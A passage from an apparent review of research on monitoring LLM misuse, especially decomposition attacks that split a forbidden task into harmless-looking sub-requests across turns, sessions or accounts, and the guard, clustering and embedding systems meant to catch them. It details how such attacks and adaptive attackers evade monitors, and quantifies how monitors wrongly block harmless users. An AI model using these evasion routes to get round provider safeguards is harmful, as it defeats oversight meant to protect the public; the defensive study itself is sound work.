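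The test is harder for a guard model than ordinary traffic because the harmless prompts also came from a set of questions about dangerous subjects. This makes it more useful, since a provider is more likely to mistakenly block people who ask harmless questions about those subjects than people who ask about recipes or holiday plans.

Some of the remaining errors are probably unavoidable. If a refused question and a permitted one depend on the same fact, two nearly identical sub-requests will have opposite labels, and training on single messages cannot separate them.

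### A classifier over a request and its answer

Sometimes the model's answer reveals what the request concealed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an exchange classifier that Anthropic built for such cases. It reads the request first, then the answer in small batches as the model writes it, and it can stop the answer partway through.

Anthropic's earlier system judged requests and answers separately and missed two kinds of jailbreak. In one, the user scatters pieces of a forbidden request across a long prompt and has the model reassemble them. In the other, the model answers in coded language that is hard to understand without reading the request.

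Running a second language model over every answer takes a lot of computing power, so the production version works in two stages. A linear probe, which does a very small calculation on the numbers inside the answering model, checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. During a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5 percent of exchanges, and the full system flagged 0.05 percent. The two-stage system needed 3.5 percent of the computing power of the earlier one.

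Red-teamers, people recruited to attack the system, found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the earlier system. At the earlier rate they would have found three or four, so luck could explain part of the improvement.

All of these attacks were jailbreaks. Scattering a request across a prompt looks a little like a decomposition attack, but the model reassembles the request, so the forbidden content appears in an answer that the classifier reads. If a robot builder puts the pieces together at home, the combined content never appears in an answer. The classifier can also consider earlier turns, which might help, but the red-teamers were trying to extract forbidden answers, so their results don't show how much.

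### A monitor that reads the conversation so far

A monitor can score each message in a conversation separately, keep a running total and raise an alarm when the total passes a threshold. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of defences against jailbreaks, tested monitors of this kind. They caught 12.11 percent of attacks and raised false alarms on 15.1 percent of clean conversations, which is worse than flagging at random. Half of the tests scored messages with a simple keyword matcher, so some of the failure may come from poor scoring.

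But even with better scoring, several answers can reveal far more together than their separate scores add up to, as in the locker example.

The alternative is to have a model read all the messages together and judge them as a whole. *One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduces TurnGate, a monitor that does this before each answer goes out. It reads the earlier requests and answers, the new request and the monitored model's draft answer, then decides whether to deliver the draft. Shen and colleagues call this response-aware defence.

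TurnGate looks for the closure turn, the first turn at which delivering the answer would give the user enough to carry out a harmful goal. For a player who may open one locker, that is the turn when the model answers the fourth question. The model's draft answer matters because the request alone doesn't determine what the user learns. If the fourth draft were "I don't know", it would bring the player no closer to the prize, and blocking it would achieve nothing.

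To train and test the monitor, Shen and colleagues generated 16,000 conversations about chemistry and cybersecurity. An automated attacker explored different lines of questioning, and an evaluator that knew the attacker's goal marked the closure turn. They matched the harmful conversations with harmless ones that had similar topics and vocabulary. They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, by rewarding it for blocking at the closure turn and penalizing it for missing an attack, blocking a harmless conversation or blocking too early. The earlier it blocked, the larger the penalty for blocking too early.

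The table gives results in percent. A block after the closure turn counts as a miss.

| Monitor | Harmless conversations let through | Attacks missed | Attacks blocked early | Attacks blocked at the closure turn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard | 99.8 | 99.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Sequential monitor, Qwen3-4B | 89.8 | 83.1 | 8.6 | 8.3 |
| Sequential monitor, GPT-5.2 | 64.8 | 41.2 | 29.6 | 29.2 |
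| Qwen3-4B, trained on reweighted labelled examples | 84.0 | 37.9 | 27.8 | 34.3 |
| TurnGate (Qwen3-4B) | 83.4 | 17.7 | 40.9 | 41.4 |

Llama Guard missed nearly every attack, as expected if each turn looks harmless. The sequential monitors are models that judge the conversation as it grows, without special training. In this role, GPT-5.2 caught more than half of the attacks but blocked over a third of the harmless conversations. TurnGate caught 82 percent of the attacks with a much smaller model, so training for this decision seems to matter more than model size.

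It still blocked about one in six harmless conversations. Shen and colleagues describe this as a low rate of over-refusal, and it is low for conversations chosen to resemble attacks, though a chemistry teacher might find it high. The rate on everyday conversations is presumably much lower, but whether chemists and security researchers can use the service depends on the rate on difficult ones.

Of the attacks it caught, TurnGate blocked half before the closure turn. Shen and colleagues give partial credit for these early blocks, and their figures imply that the average one came a little less than halfway to closure, or at about turn two of an attack that closes at turn four. The monitor therefore often reacts to the direction of a conversation without having identified the answer that completes the task.

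A live attacker is harder to stop than a recorded one because it can go back and try another line of questions after being blocked. Against a live, automated attacker, TurnGate cut attack success by up to 45 percent in one category of harm and up to 40 percent in another, neither of which it had been trained on. These figures are maximums, so the typical reduction was smaller.

Waiting for the draft answer also makes the service slower. Sun and colleagues point out that a guard that reads only the request can finish while the model is still processing it, so the user notices no delay. A monitor that needs the answer has to either hold the text back, which delays the first word, or let the beginning through with no way to recall it.

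*THRD* (2026) avoids the delay by judging each answer after the user has received it and using the verdict on the next turn. The reasoning is that one partly helpful answer is rarely a complete violation. That may be true of a jailbreak that builds up gradually, but the reasoning fits split tasks poorly, because the last answer may be the most useful one and the attacker has no reason to continue after getting it.

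### When a flag comes early enough

The moment of harm is easier to locate with an agent, because an agent takes actions. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) uses this to define a "harm window", which opens when the agent first commits to anything harmful and closes when it carries out the final goal. Suppose the office that forbids one team to take all ten meeting rooms also forbids cancelling other people's bookings, and the agent has to cancel one to free up room seven. The window opens when the agent announces the cancellation and closes when it books the tenth room.

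A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls inside the window. Most earlier tests measured whether a monitor flagged a harmful conversation at all, so a monitor that flagged the first message got the same score as one that recognized the harmful task.

The benchmark contains about 6,200 transcripts. The decomposition part uses 582 harmful tasks and 583 harmless ones from an existing dataset, and the harmful tasks have a median of seven sub-requests each. Another part covers prompt injection, in which someone plants an instruction in an email or web page that the agent reads. Pramod and colleagues wanted to know whether one monitor could handle both threats.

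The four monitors in the table all run on the same 26-billion-parameter open-weight model from Google. The last two columns give percentages of split tasks, with the false-alarm rate held to 10 percent or less.

| What the monitor judges | AUC | Attacks flagged | First flag in the harm window |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's current message alone | 0.90 | 78 | 33 |
| All the tasks so far, taken together | 0.96 | 96 | 17 |
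| The agent's current action, given the conversation so far | 0.95 | 94 | 43 |
| Passages that a first step extracts from the conversation | 0.95 | 93 | 50 |

Judging the tasks together worked very well on split tasks, but its AUC on prompt injection was 0.52, about the same as chance. Judging the agent's current action gave AUCs of 0.95 and 0.99. This makes sense because in a prompt injection the user's tasks are harmless and it is the agent's behaviour that is harmful.

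The first row is surprising because a monitor that reads one message at a time reached an AUC of 0.90, far above the 0.60 and 0.76 that Brown and colleagues measured on sub-requests. One possible explanation is that many of these tasks include a step that is plainly harmful once the agent performs it, even if the request for it sounded innocent. Consistent with this, the harm window often opens several sub-requests before the final one. Such tasks are easier to detect than those in which every action is innocent by itself, so an AUC of 0.95 is probably too high an estimate for a well-split task.

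Nearly all of the flags outside the window came before it. An early flag prevents the harm just as well as one inside the window, and the false-alarm rate already accounts for the effect on harmless users. Pramod and colleagues inspected 21 early flags and found that many fell on preparatory steps, while only one came when nothing harmful had appeared. Accepting flags up to four messages early raised the scores of the monitors they checked by 14 to 27 percentage points. Timing matters more if a human reviewer has to confirm each flag, since an early one may leave the reviewer with little to look at.

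The monitors also had trouble with refusals. Pramod and colleagues altered copies of the harmful conversations so that the agent refuses to continue. When the agent refused at the first harmful step, monitors that judge actions still flagged 28 to 48 percent of the copies with most of the models tested. The researchers count these flags as false alarms because no harm followed. But a provider trying to identify people who attempt misuse might want these flags, so a monitor for blocking actions and a monitor for investigating accounts may need different definitions of an error.

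The scores warrant caution, partly because one model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated the tools, and other models marked where each harm window opens. When a second model marked 40 of the conversations, it chose exactly the same message in 67.5 percent of them. The researchers also picked the thresholds that scored best on the test data, and choosing them in advance lowered the window scores by about 12 points on average. They say the benchmark doesn't measure how well a monitor would work against someone trying to evade it.

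A monitor uses more compute if it re-reads the whole conversation after each new message. In a conversation of 40 messages of equal length, it would process 1 + 2 + … + 40 = 820 messages' worth of text, compared with 40 if it read each message only once.

### A record for each account

A conversation monitor carries nothing over when the user opens a new chat. *SoK* (2026), a survey of multi-turn jailbreaks, notes that some attacks can't be recognised without linking sessions. If the sessions share an account, the provider can keep a record across them.

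The obvious record to keep is a rolling window of the account's most recent requests. Brown and colleagues found that this works when a large share of the requests are harmful. But a judge model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the window holds fewer than 100 requests, and unrelated traffic pushes the relevant ones out.

They therefore designed a buffer that keeps the most suspicious requests instead of the latest. The tuned Llama Guard scores every request, and the buffer holds the highest-scoring ones, up to 30, however old they are. With each new request, a judge model reads the buffer from most to least suspicious and decides whether the user is harmful. If so, the provider refuses that user's later requests.

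A rough calculation shows the advantage. Suppose an account has sent 400 requests, 20 of which belong to a split task. A rolling window of 30 requests would contain 1.5 of the 20 on average. If the scores of harmful and harmless requests follow bell curves of equal width, a scorer with an AUC of 0.76 would put about six of the 20 into a buffer of the same size. The judge would still have to detect those six among 24 harmless requests, and it would never receive the other 14.

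| Judge | AUC for single requests | AUC for users, with the buffer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, tuned | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.71 | 0.86 |

The larger judge was worse at assessing single requests but much better at assessing the buffer. Brown and colleagues think this is because it learns better from what it reads. The smaller model gained only 0.03 from a buffer of up to 30 requests, so storing the history helps little unless the judge can reason about how the requests fit together.

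The buffer reduces the effect of unrelated traffic but doesn't remove it. As the share of harmful requests fell, false alarms rose for every classifier tested.

The simulated users may also have been easier to identify than real ones. Brown and colleagues created each user by drawing between 10 and 400 requests from their collection. If each question supplied at most 12 sub-requests, as in their attacks, a user with 200 harmful requests must have had pieces of at least 17 different questions. The judge could flag such a user for repeatedly asking about dangerous subjects, without working out what the answers would reveal when combined. Someone who splits one task into six pieces and then leaves provides much less evidence.

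An account record also fails if the attacker uses a second account. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) therefore looks for patterns across many accounts at once.

### When attackers are rare

In most of these experiments a large share of the conversations or users were harmful. In a real service almost none are, and this changes what a flag means. Suppose one account in 10,000 is malicious and a monitor detects 80 percent of those. Among a million accounts, 100 are malicious and the monitor flags 80 of them. The number of harmless accounts it flags depends on the false-alarm rate:

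| False-alarm rate | Malicious accounts flagged | Harmless accounts flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are malicious |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 80 | 1,000 | 7.4% |
| 0.01% | 80 | 100 | 44% |

In general, if p is the share of accounts that are malicious, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate:

share of flagged accounts that are malicious = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

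If a monitor wrongly flags only one harmless account in 100, more than 99 percent of the accounts it flags would therefore be harmless. If the provider suspended every flagged account, it would lock out 9,999 harmless users to stop 80 harmful ones. These figures assume that one account in 10,000 is harmful. If the true rate were one in 100,000, only 7.4 percent of the accounts flagged by even the monitor with a 0.01 percent false-alarm rate would be harmful.

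Pramod and colleagues warn that this makes a benchmark's precision, the share of flags that are correct, a poor guide to real use. Suppose a monitor catches 94 percent of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 10 percent of harmless ones. If half of all conversations are harmful, about nine in ten of its flags are correct. If one in 10,000 is harmful, about one flag in a thousand is correct.

AUC has a related weakness. It covers all possible thresholds, while a provider can use only the strictest. If scores again follow two bell curves of equal width, each AUC corresponds to these detection rates:

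| AUC | Detected at 1% false alarms | Detected at 0.01% false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.76 | 9% | 0.3% |
| 0.86 | 21% | 1.4% |
| 0.96 | 56% | 11% |
| 0.999 | 98% | 74% |

Real scores won't follow these curves exactly, especially at the extremes. But the table suggests that the account buffer's AUC of 0.86, though a clear improvement in the experiment, is far too low for suspending accounts automatically. Detecting 80 percent of attackers at a false-alarm rate of 0.01 percent would require an AUC above 0.999.

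False alarms also accumulate over many requests. Anthropic's classifier flagged 0.05 percent of exchanges. If flags fell at random, a harmless user who sent 100 requests would have a 4.9 percent chance of at least one flag. A provider that suspended accounts after a single flag would be poor at identifying malicious users, even if its classifier was excellent at identifying harmful exchanges.

Checking in stages helps because the first check can often be wrong if all it does is trigger a second one. If a more careful review of the 10,079 accounts flagged at a 1 percent false-alarm rate kept 90 percent of the malicious accounts and cleared 99 percent of the harmless ones, 72 malicious and about 100 harmless accounts would remain, so 42 percent of the remaining flags would be correct. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. In practice, a research chemist whose questions trigger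 the first check is likely to trigger the second too.

False alarms are already more common on some topics than others. The first version of Anthropic's system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), refused 0.38 percent of production traffic. In a test by its developers, the classifiers blocked 3.4 percent of chemistry-related queries that the model itself hadn't refused.

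## Linking requests across sessions and accounts

A monitor that keeps a record for each account can group requests by account. If the robot builder asks about motors from one account and batteries from another, the provider has both questions but nothing that marks them as related. The monitor then has to search all users' earlier requests for the ones that belong with the new one before it can assess them together.

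Sun and colleagues point out two ways the search can go wrong. If the monitor splits one attacker's requests into separate groups, the attack may go undetected because no group contains enough of it. If it groups unrelated people's requests together, harmless questions can look like parts of an attack. Looser grouping makes the first error rarer and the second more common.

### Why topic is a poor guide

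Search systems often use an embedding model to find related texts. The model turns each text into a long list of numbers called a vector, and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how close two vectors are in direction, and is 1 when the directions are the same.

Such a model is good at finding other questions about batteries, but much worse at finding the other questions about building the same robot. The builder's battery question resembles a phone repairer's question far more than it resembles the builder's own question about motor torque. Liao and colleagues note that pieces of one task can differ sharply in wording, topic and level of detail. Their shared purpose isn't stated in any of them.

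Topic still helps link requests for some tasks. The pieces of a hacking task may all concern the same program or files, and the first system below relies on these shared details.

### Clustering requests as they arrive

Davis Brown, who led the work on the account buffer, and a largely new team built a monitor that groups conversations from all users while the traffic is live. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* describes how it handles each new request to an agent:

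1. A standard monitor reads the request and the conversation so far, and gives them a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. An embedding model turns the same text into a vector.
3. The system compares the vector with the centre of every existing cluster of conversations. The request joins the closest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough. Each cluster keeps a list of its most suspicious contents.
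4. The system escalates the request if its own score is high, or if the cluster has collected enough suspicious material from other sessions. All other requests go through.
5. For an escalated request, a language model reads it together with the most suspicious earlier entries in the cluster, then allows or refuses it.

In the fourth step, the system adds up the highest scores in the cluster. Suppose it triggers a review when the top three scores total at least 1.2. Three requests that score 0.4, 0.45 and 0.5 would each pass a filter that blocks at 0.8, but their total of 1.35 would trigger a review. The system uses the total only to decide whether a language model takes a closer look, as a running total is a poor way to decide whether a task is harmful. But pieces that score near zero add almost nothing to the total, so a very well-split task might never reach that model.

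Comparing each request with cluster centres keeps the system fast. If a million earlier conversations fell into 5,000 clusters, each new request would need 5,000 comparisons instead of a million.

The researchers knew of no published attack of this kind on agents, so they built one. An open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, supervised several GPT-5.2 agents, each of which received only one piece of a hacking exercise. The supervisor solved none of ten hard exercises alone and 36.7 to 40.0 percent with the agents' help. GLM-5, another open-weight model, solved 90 percent of them alone, so an attacker who had it would gain little from splitting these exercises.

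They then mixed the attack conversations at random into 10 or 100 times as many harmless ones, mostly from coding agents. They compared against a standard monitor that used the same model, GPT-4.1-mini, but judged each conversation alone. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused at least one of the attack's harmful requests. The table gives the results in percent.

| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
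| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | Standard | 75.0 | 2.72 |
| 10 | Clustering | 81.1 to 87.2 | 2.35 to 3.09 |
| 100 | Standard | 55 | 1.47 |
| 100 | Clustering | 65.8 | 1.47 |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0 | 9.01 |
| 100 | Clustering | 85.0 | 4.30 |

Clustering caught about 11 percentage points more attacks at the same false-alarm rate, or halved the false alarms for the same number of attacks caught. The researchers say that this advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows, but in these figures the gap stays fairly steady, and the clearer change is that both monitors perform worse.

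The clustering monitor also caught attacks earlier, though its slow detections still left attackers time to do a good deal. At the setting that caught 85 percent of attacks, the researchers' measure of slow detections was 25.4 harmful steps, compared with 37.2 for a standard monitor that caught 68.3 percent. The researchers count a missed attack at its full length, so part of this improvement comes from missing fewer attacks.

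About 99 percent of requests took hardly longer than with the standard monitor, because only the escalated ones wait for the second language model.

The false alarms are harder to accept. In a test with 272 attack conversations and 27,200 harmless ones, a false alarm rate of 4.30 percent means about 1,170 harmless conversations are interrupted. Attacks probably make up a much smaller share of real traffic. The test also used a deliberately strict policy that forbade the kind of hacking exercises students do. According to the judging model's instructions, this policy can block legitimate defensive work.

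Six people spent two months trying to get past the monitor, with full access to its scores and clusters. They found both grouping errors. Changes in vocabulary could scatter one attack over neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review. Ambiguous requests could stay in a cluster's memory too long and cause false alarms for later users. In response, the researchers let the monitor draw on several nearby clusters for each request, removed duplicates, and ranked the stored evidence by how suspicious it was.

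The monitor also unexpectedly helped detect jailbreak development. People working on a jailbreak tend to reuse variants of it under different user names, and the monitor flagged them more often as the variants accumulated. The researchers don't claim to have solved the original problem, since someone who puts enough effort into hiding the pieces can still complete part of a task.

### Searching by purpose

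Liao and colleagues tackle the weakness of topic directly by training an embedding model to place requests with the same purpose close together. They start from MiniLM, a public model with only 22 million parameters, and a collection of harmful and harmless tasks already split into pieces. Each training batch contains two pieces from each of 256 tasks. For a piece x and its partner x′, training reduces a loss of roughly this form:

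loss = −log [ e^(s(x, x′)/τ) / Σ e^(s/τ) ]

Here s is cosine similarity and τ is a constant that sets how much differences in similarity count. The sum covers the matching pair and the pairs that mix pieces from different tasks.

Suppose τ is 0.1, and the builder's battery question has a similarity of 0.2 to the motor question and 0.6 to the phone repairer's question. The fraction in brackets is then 0.018 and the loss, using natural logarithms, is 4.0. If training raises the first similarity to 0.7 and lowers the second to 0.3, the fraction rises to 0.98 and the loss falls to 0.02.

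When a new request arrives, the trained model retrieves the most similar requests from a bank of earlier ones. A guard model takes the new request and the retrieved ones as input, infers the likely task they serve, and labels it harmful or harmless. Its instructions include an example of unrelated questions labelled harmless, which should reduce false alarms when the search retrieves unrelated requests.

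Liao and colleagues tested the search on 334 tasks held out of training, half of them harmful, which were split into 2,005 pieces in all. They measured recall at ten, the share of the other pieces from the same task that appear among a piece's ten closest neighbours. They also had another model reword the pieces to make matching by vocabulary harder.

| Embedding model | Parameters | Recall at ten, original wording | Recall at ten, reworded |
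| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiniLM before training | 22 million | 0.691 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3-Embedding | 600 million | 0.719 | 0.588 |
| MiniLM trained on shared purpose | 22 million | 0.766 | 0.649 |

A small model trained for this job did better than one with over 25 times as many parameters. But ordinary topic search still found more than half of the pieces, so the pieces in this collection must reveal a fair amount about their task's subject. Each task has about six pieces, so a recall of 0.649 means finding roughly three of the other five. The guard model receives at most the five closest neighbours, and only half of the other pieces are among them, so roughly half of what it receives alongside a request comes from other tasks.

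The next table shows how well four guard models did with those five neighbours. Recall is the share of harmful pieces they flagged, and precision is the share of flags that were correct. All figures are percentages.

| Guard model | Recall | Precision | Harmless pieces flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.0 | 85.9 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.1 | 91.3 | 8.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.5 | 91.2 | 9.0 |
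| Qwen3-14B | 58.5 | 95.3 | 3.5 |

Llama did better with more context, flagging only 49.5 percent of the harmful pieces when it saw one neighbour instead of five. The embedding model used for the search also mattered. With the others, Llama flagged at most 70.3 percent. Qwen3-14B, a larger guard model, made few false alarms but still missed over two fifths of the harmful pieces.

Liao and colleagues also gave the guard models five pieces known to come from the same task. Llama's recall was then 77.5 percent, barely higher than with the trained search. It missed more than a fifth of the harmful pieces even when given nearly the whole task, so better linking alone would not have prevented those misses. Correct grouping did help harmless users, because Llama's precision rose to 94.9 percent. That works out at about 46 false alarms among the 903 harmless pieces, compared with 81 when the search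 chose the neighbours.

Just over half of these pieces were harmful, so precision would be far lower in real traffic, where attackers are rare.

### Unrelated traffic and lookalikes

A real bank of requests would be far bigger, so Liao and colleagues also mixed the pieces with 50,000 real messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. With their trained model, the closest neighbour came from the same task for 95.7 percent of requests, which suggests that the volume of unrelated traffic is not the main difficulty.

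The rate fell to 77.2 percent when the researchers gave each request five close lookalikes from other tasks. The overall result stayed the same when they also added the pieces of 24 competing tasks, but it differed widely between harmless and harmful requests. Across the five embedding models tested, the closest neighbour was correct for 88.0 to 95.7 percent of harmless requests and only 51.3 to 62.2 percent of harmful ones.

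The search therefore works worst on the requests it is meant to link. Liao and colleagues don't explain why, but the harmful tasks in the collection may resemble one another more than the harmless ones do. If so, some mistakes would matter less, because retrieving a request from another harmful task could still lead the guard model to the right verdict. They tested only the search in this part of the study, so the results don't show how many attacks the guard model would have missed.

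The lookalikes were also unusually difficult for the trained model, because the researchers had used that model to pick them. It still ranked a correct match first most often, but another model, Harrier, found more of the pieces in its top ten results.

### A system that ignores accounts

In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) assume that requests reach the provider in one mixed, anonymous stream, with no account, session or address to connect them. Bowen Sun, the first author, also led the later paper on unlinkable identities.

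TwinGate relies on two embedding models instead of a language model that reads and judges a group of requests. One compares plain meaning and gets no further training. The other learns to place the pieces of a harmful task together, using a one-sided version of the training described above. This training moves the pieces of a harmful task closer to each other, but uses harmless requests only to push the harmful groups away. A version trained to pull harmless tasks together as well did much worse. The training also includes each complete harmful request as a shared reference point, since two pieces that are both close to it can't be far from each other.

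TwinGate then handles a new request as follows:

1. If its plain meaning nearly matches that of an earlier request, it gets the same decision as the earlier one.
2. If not, the system checks its distance from all earlier requests according to the second model, and blocks it if any of them is very close.
3. If neither applies, the request goes through.

Without the first rule, the second might block popular harmless questions, because each repeat would lie right next to the previous one.

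The first piece of a task normally passes because there are no earlier pieces to match it against. In a test where one close match among earlier requests was enough to trigger a block, TwinGate caught 77 percent of harmful tasks. Its first block came at the 2.65th request on average, after the attacker had received one or two answers. Requiring three matches cut the share caught to 51 percent.

Sun and colleagues trained and tested TwinGate on 3.62 million requests. In the main test, it blocked at least one piece of more than 76 percent of the harmful tasks, while blocking under 0.2 percent of harmless requests. A monitor that read a fixed window of recent requests caught a comparable share of the harmful tasks but flagged more than 10 percent of the harmless requests. TwinGate is fast because its embedding models are small. On four GPUs, it handled over 1,700 requests a second, and 99 percent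 of them took less than 300 milliseconds. Much of this checking can happen while the main model reads the request.

The researchers also tested TwinGate against live attacks. An automated attacker that succeeded about 99 percent of the time against an undefended model succeeded 9 percent of the time against TwinGate. Attacks adapted to the system, including one by an attacker who had a copy of its internal workings, succeeded at most 18 percent of the time. Live attackers did worse than the recorded tasks would suggest because their failed attempts also went into the store, which gave TwinGate more requests to match later pieces against.

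These are the best figures of the three systems, but the test for false blocks was easier. Its harmless requests came from general collections of instructions and chats, after the researchers removed anything a guard model flagged. Few of the people who wrote them would have wanted the same help as an attacker. The false-block rate could be much higher for matched benign requests. Sun and colleagues later tested adapted versions of both TwinGate and the clustering monitor on such requests.

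### What the provider has to keep

All three systems need a history of other people's requests, but they store different things:

| System | What it stores | What it needs to know about users | What decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clustering monitor | Cluster centres and excerpts from suspicious conversations | Which session each excerpt came from | A language model that reads across sessions |
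| Purpose-trained search | The text of earlier requests | Nothing | A guard model that reads the request and its neighbours |
| TwinGate | Two vectors and a decision for each request | Nothing | Distance from earlier requests |

The clustering monitor stores the least text from ordinary users because it saves excerpts only from conversations that look suspicious. As a result, it misses pieces of a task that look entirely innocent. The other two systems can in principle link such pieces, but they must store some information from every user, since no one can tell in advance which harmless-looking question is part of a harmful task.

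Linking requests also requires storing them for long enough. One of TwinGate's GPUs can hold about 6 million requests. At 1,000 requests a second, it would fill up in 100 minutes, but the robot builder may ask about motors on Monday and batteries on Thursday. TwinGate therefore merges similar old entries and discards those that have gone longest without a match. In a test with the pieces of each task spread as far apart as possible, detection held up well when the store could hold a quarter of the traffic, but became much worse at a tenth. At 1,000 requests a second, a quarter of a week's traffic is about 150 million requests, enough to fill 25 such GPUs for each of the system's two databases.

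Sun and colleagues acknowledge that storing requests indefinitely would conflict with privacy principles, and present the smaller store as a partial remedy. Keeping vectors instead of text may be less private than it sounds, because to be useful the vectors must record what a request was about and, in the second model's case, what its author might be planning.

Liao and colleagues note that some companies already save chats so that their models can remember a user's earlier conversations. Turning those saved chats into a searchable bank is therefore a small technical step. But a user who turns on a memory feature expects the model to consult their own history, whereas these systems compare that history with strangers' chats. In the clustering monitor, a language model may read part of someone's conversation because another person asked something similar.

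### Innocent users in the wrong group

People often ask similar questions for unrelated reasons. Suppose a hundred people a day ask each of the robot builder's questions, some to repair phones and others to do homework. The provider then receives the full set of questions every day, whether or not anyone is building a robot.

Each system can wrongly block users over such coincidences in its own way. The clustering monitor's judge is instructed to treat similar offensive steps in different sessions as strong evidence of organised misuse. Thirty students doing the same security exercise from thirty accounts would produce that pattern. The judge is also instructed not to refuse merely because someone mentions such exercises, but the test couldn't show how well this protects students, because its policy counted the exercises themselves as misuse.

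TwinGate can block a person because of something a single stranger asked. If the second model places a chemistry teacher's question close to one that someone else asked an hour earlier, the system blocks the teacher, even if both questions were harmless. Anyone who later asks nearly the same thing is then blocked too. The researchers tested whether an attacker could exploit this by planting requests designed to get other users blocked, and the false-block rate stayed at about 0.2 percent. That is reassuring about sabotage, but it is weaker evidence of how often people who work on sensitive subjects would be blocked by coincidence.

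The guard model in the third system might at least detect that the requests don't fit together. Liao and colleagues still warn that it may combine unrelated requests into what looks like a harmful plan. They recommend the method for monitoring and for choosing which cases to review more closely, not as a complete defence.

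## What monitoring can achieve when accounts cannot be linked

The clustering monitor, the purpose-trained search and TwinGate all have to guess from the content of requests which ones belong together. In their paper on unlinkable identities, Sun and colleagues consider a provider that understands every request perfectly but can't tell who is collecting the answers. They conclude that it couldn't reliably stop attackers who retry without also blocking many honest users. To do better, it would need evidence from outside the requests, or some control over how people use the answers.

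### What the provider knows

The provider in their model is much better equipped than any real one. It has every request anyone has sent, together with account, timing and routing data, and it knows exactly which requests those data link. It also has unlimited computing power and a perfect table of which piece of which forbidden task each request supplies. But it has to allow or block each request before the answer goes out, without seeing future requests.

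The provider also doesn't know who ends up with the answers. Sun and colleagues use the term "access coalition" for a person or group that can combine all the answers it receives. A robot builder with three unconnected accounts is one coalition spread over three linkable groups.

A real monitor with the same evidence can't beat this ideal provider, because the ideal provider could ignore its extra knowledge and copy the monitor's decisions. Any limit on the ideal provider therefore applies to real monitors too.

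### Two worlds with the same traffic

Suppose three new accounts ask about motor torque, battery life and sensor calibration. They could all belong to the robot builder, who uses the answers to write the forbidden plan, or they could belong to a student, a phone repairer and an engineer who never meet. The wording, accounts and times would be the same in both cases.

A monitor that sees the same things in both worlds has to act the same way in both. If it allows all three questions, the builder gets the plan in the first world and nothing bad happens in the second. If it blocks the battery question, it stops an attack in the first world and turns away an innocent phone repairer in the second.

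Analysing the requests more closely doesn't help. Sun and colleagues extend the proof to anything the service computes from the requests, including draft answers, embeddings, classifier scores and the model's internal activations, since these would also be the same in both worlds. A monitor that reads draft answers, as TurnGate does, may still be useful because it can hold back part of an answer, but the draft doesn't reveal who will combine it with what other information.

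In practice the two worlds may not look identical. The builder might open all three accounts within a minute or pay for them with the same card, and the formal model lets the provider use such clues. The proof covers attackers who leave no such clues, but we can't infer from it how many real attackers manage that.

### The price of stopping a single attempt

A provider that can't tell whether an attack is under way can still lower the chance that one succeeds by blocking some requests for a piece the attacker needs, if it accepts that it will also block some legitimate requests.

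Suppose that during one attack ten honest people ask the battery question, twenty ask about sensors and thirty ask about motors. The builder asks each question once, and nothing distinguishes the builder's requests from the others. Blocking any one of the builder's questions ruins the robot plan, and the battery question is the one the fewest honest people ask. If the provider blocks one of the eleven battery questions at random, it has a one in eleven chance of stopping the builder and a ten in eleven chance of blocking an honest person. However it chooses among the battery questions, it blocks ten honest requests on average for every attack it stops.

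Sun and colleagues prove that the best any provider can do is:

attack success = max(0, 1 − B/D)

B is the average number of matched benign requests the provider blocks during the attack. D is the number it would have to block to stop every task for certain. D is the sum, over all tasks, of honest users' requests for the piece of each task that the fewest of them ask for. For the robot alone, D is 10. If the provider is willing to block one honest request on average, the builder succeeds 90 percent of the time.

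The provider can reach this limit with a weighted coin toss. It blocks every battery question in one attack out of ten and none in the other nine. When there are many tasks, one toss should decide for all of them, because with separate tosses an attacker who would accept any of the tasks would probably find one unprotected.

The formula assumes that the attacker fixes all the requests in advance, tries each piece once and needs different pieces for different tasks.

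Sun and colleagues apply it to 91 programming tasks with 365 pieces in total, or about four per task. They begin with one matched benign request for each piece. Every task then costs one honest request to stop, so D is 91, and full protection blocks 91 of the 365 matched benign requests, or 24.9 percent. Smaller budgets buy proportionally less:

| Share of matched benign requests blocked | Number blocked on average (B) | Attack success |
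| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0 | 100% |
| 1% | 3.65 | 96% |
| 10% | 36.5 | 60% |
| 24.9% | 91 | 0% |

More benign traffic doesn't change these percentages if demand for every piece grows equally, because B and D then grow together. In the full collection of 11,393 matched benign requests, demand ranges from 10 to 53 requests per piece. The provider can pick the least popular piece of each task, which reduces the number of benign requests affected by full protection to 1,998, or 17.5 percent. With a 1 percent budget, attacks would still succeed about 94 percent of the time.

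A provider that only wanted to stop as many tasks as possible could start with those that require blocking the fewest benign requests. Stopping a quarter of the tasks this way would mean blocking 2.2 percent of the matched benign requests.

### Recognisable accounts and fresh ones

The 17.5 percent figure is based on the assumption that honest users also use accounts the provider has never seen. Suppose instead that all the honest battery questions come from a repair shop's regular account. The provider can then block the first battery question from any account and allow the later ones. The shop has one question blocked, and the builder gets no answer because he asks only once from a new account.

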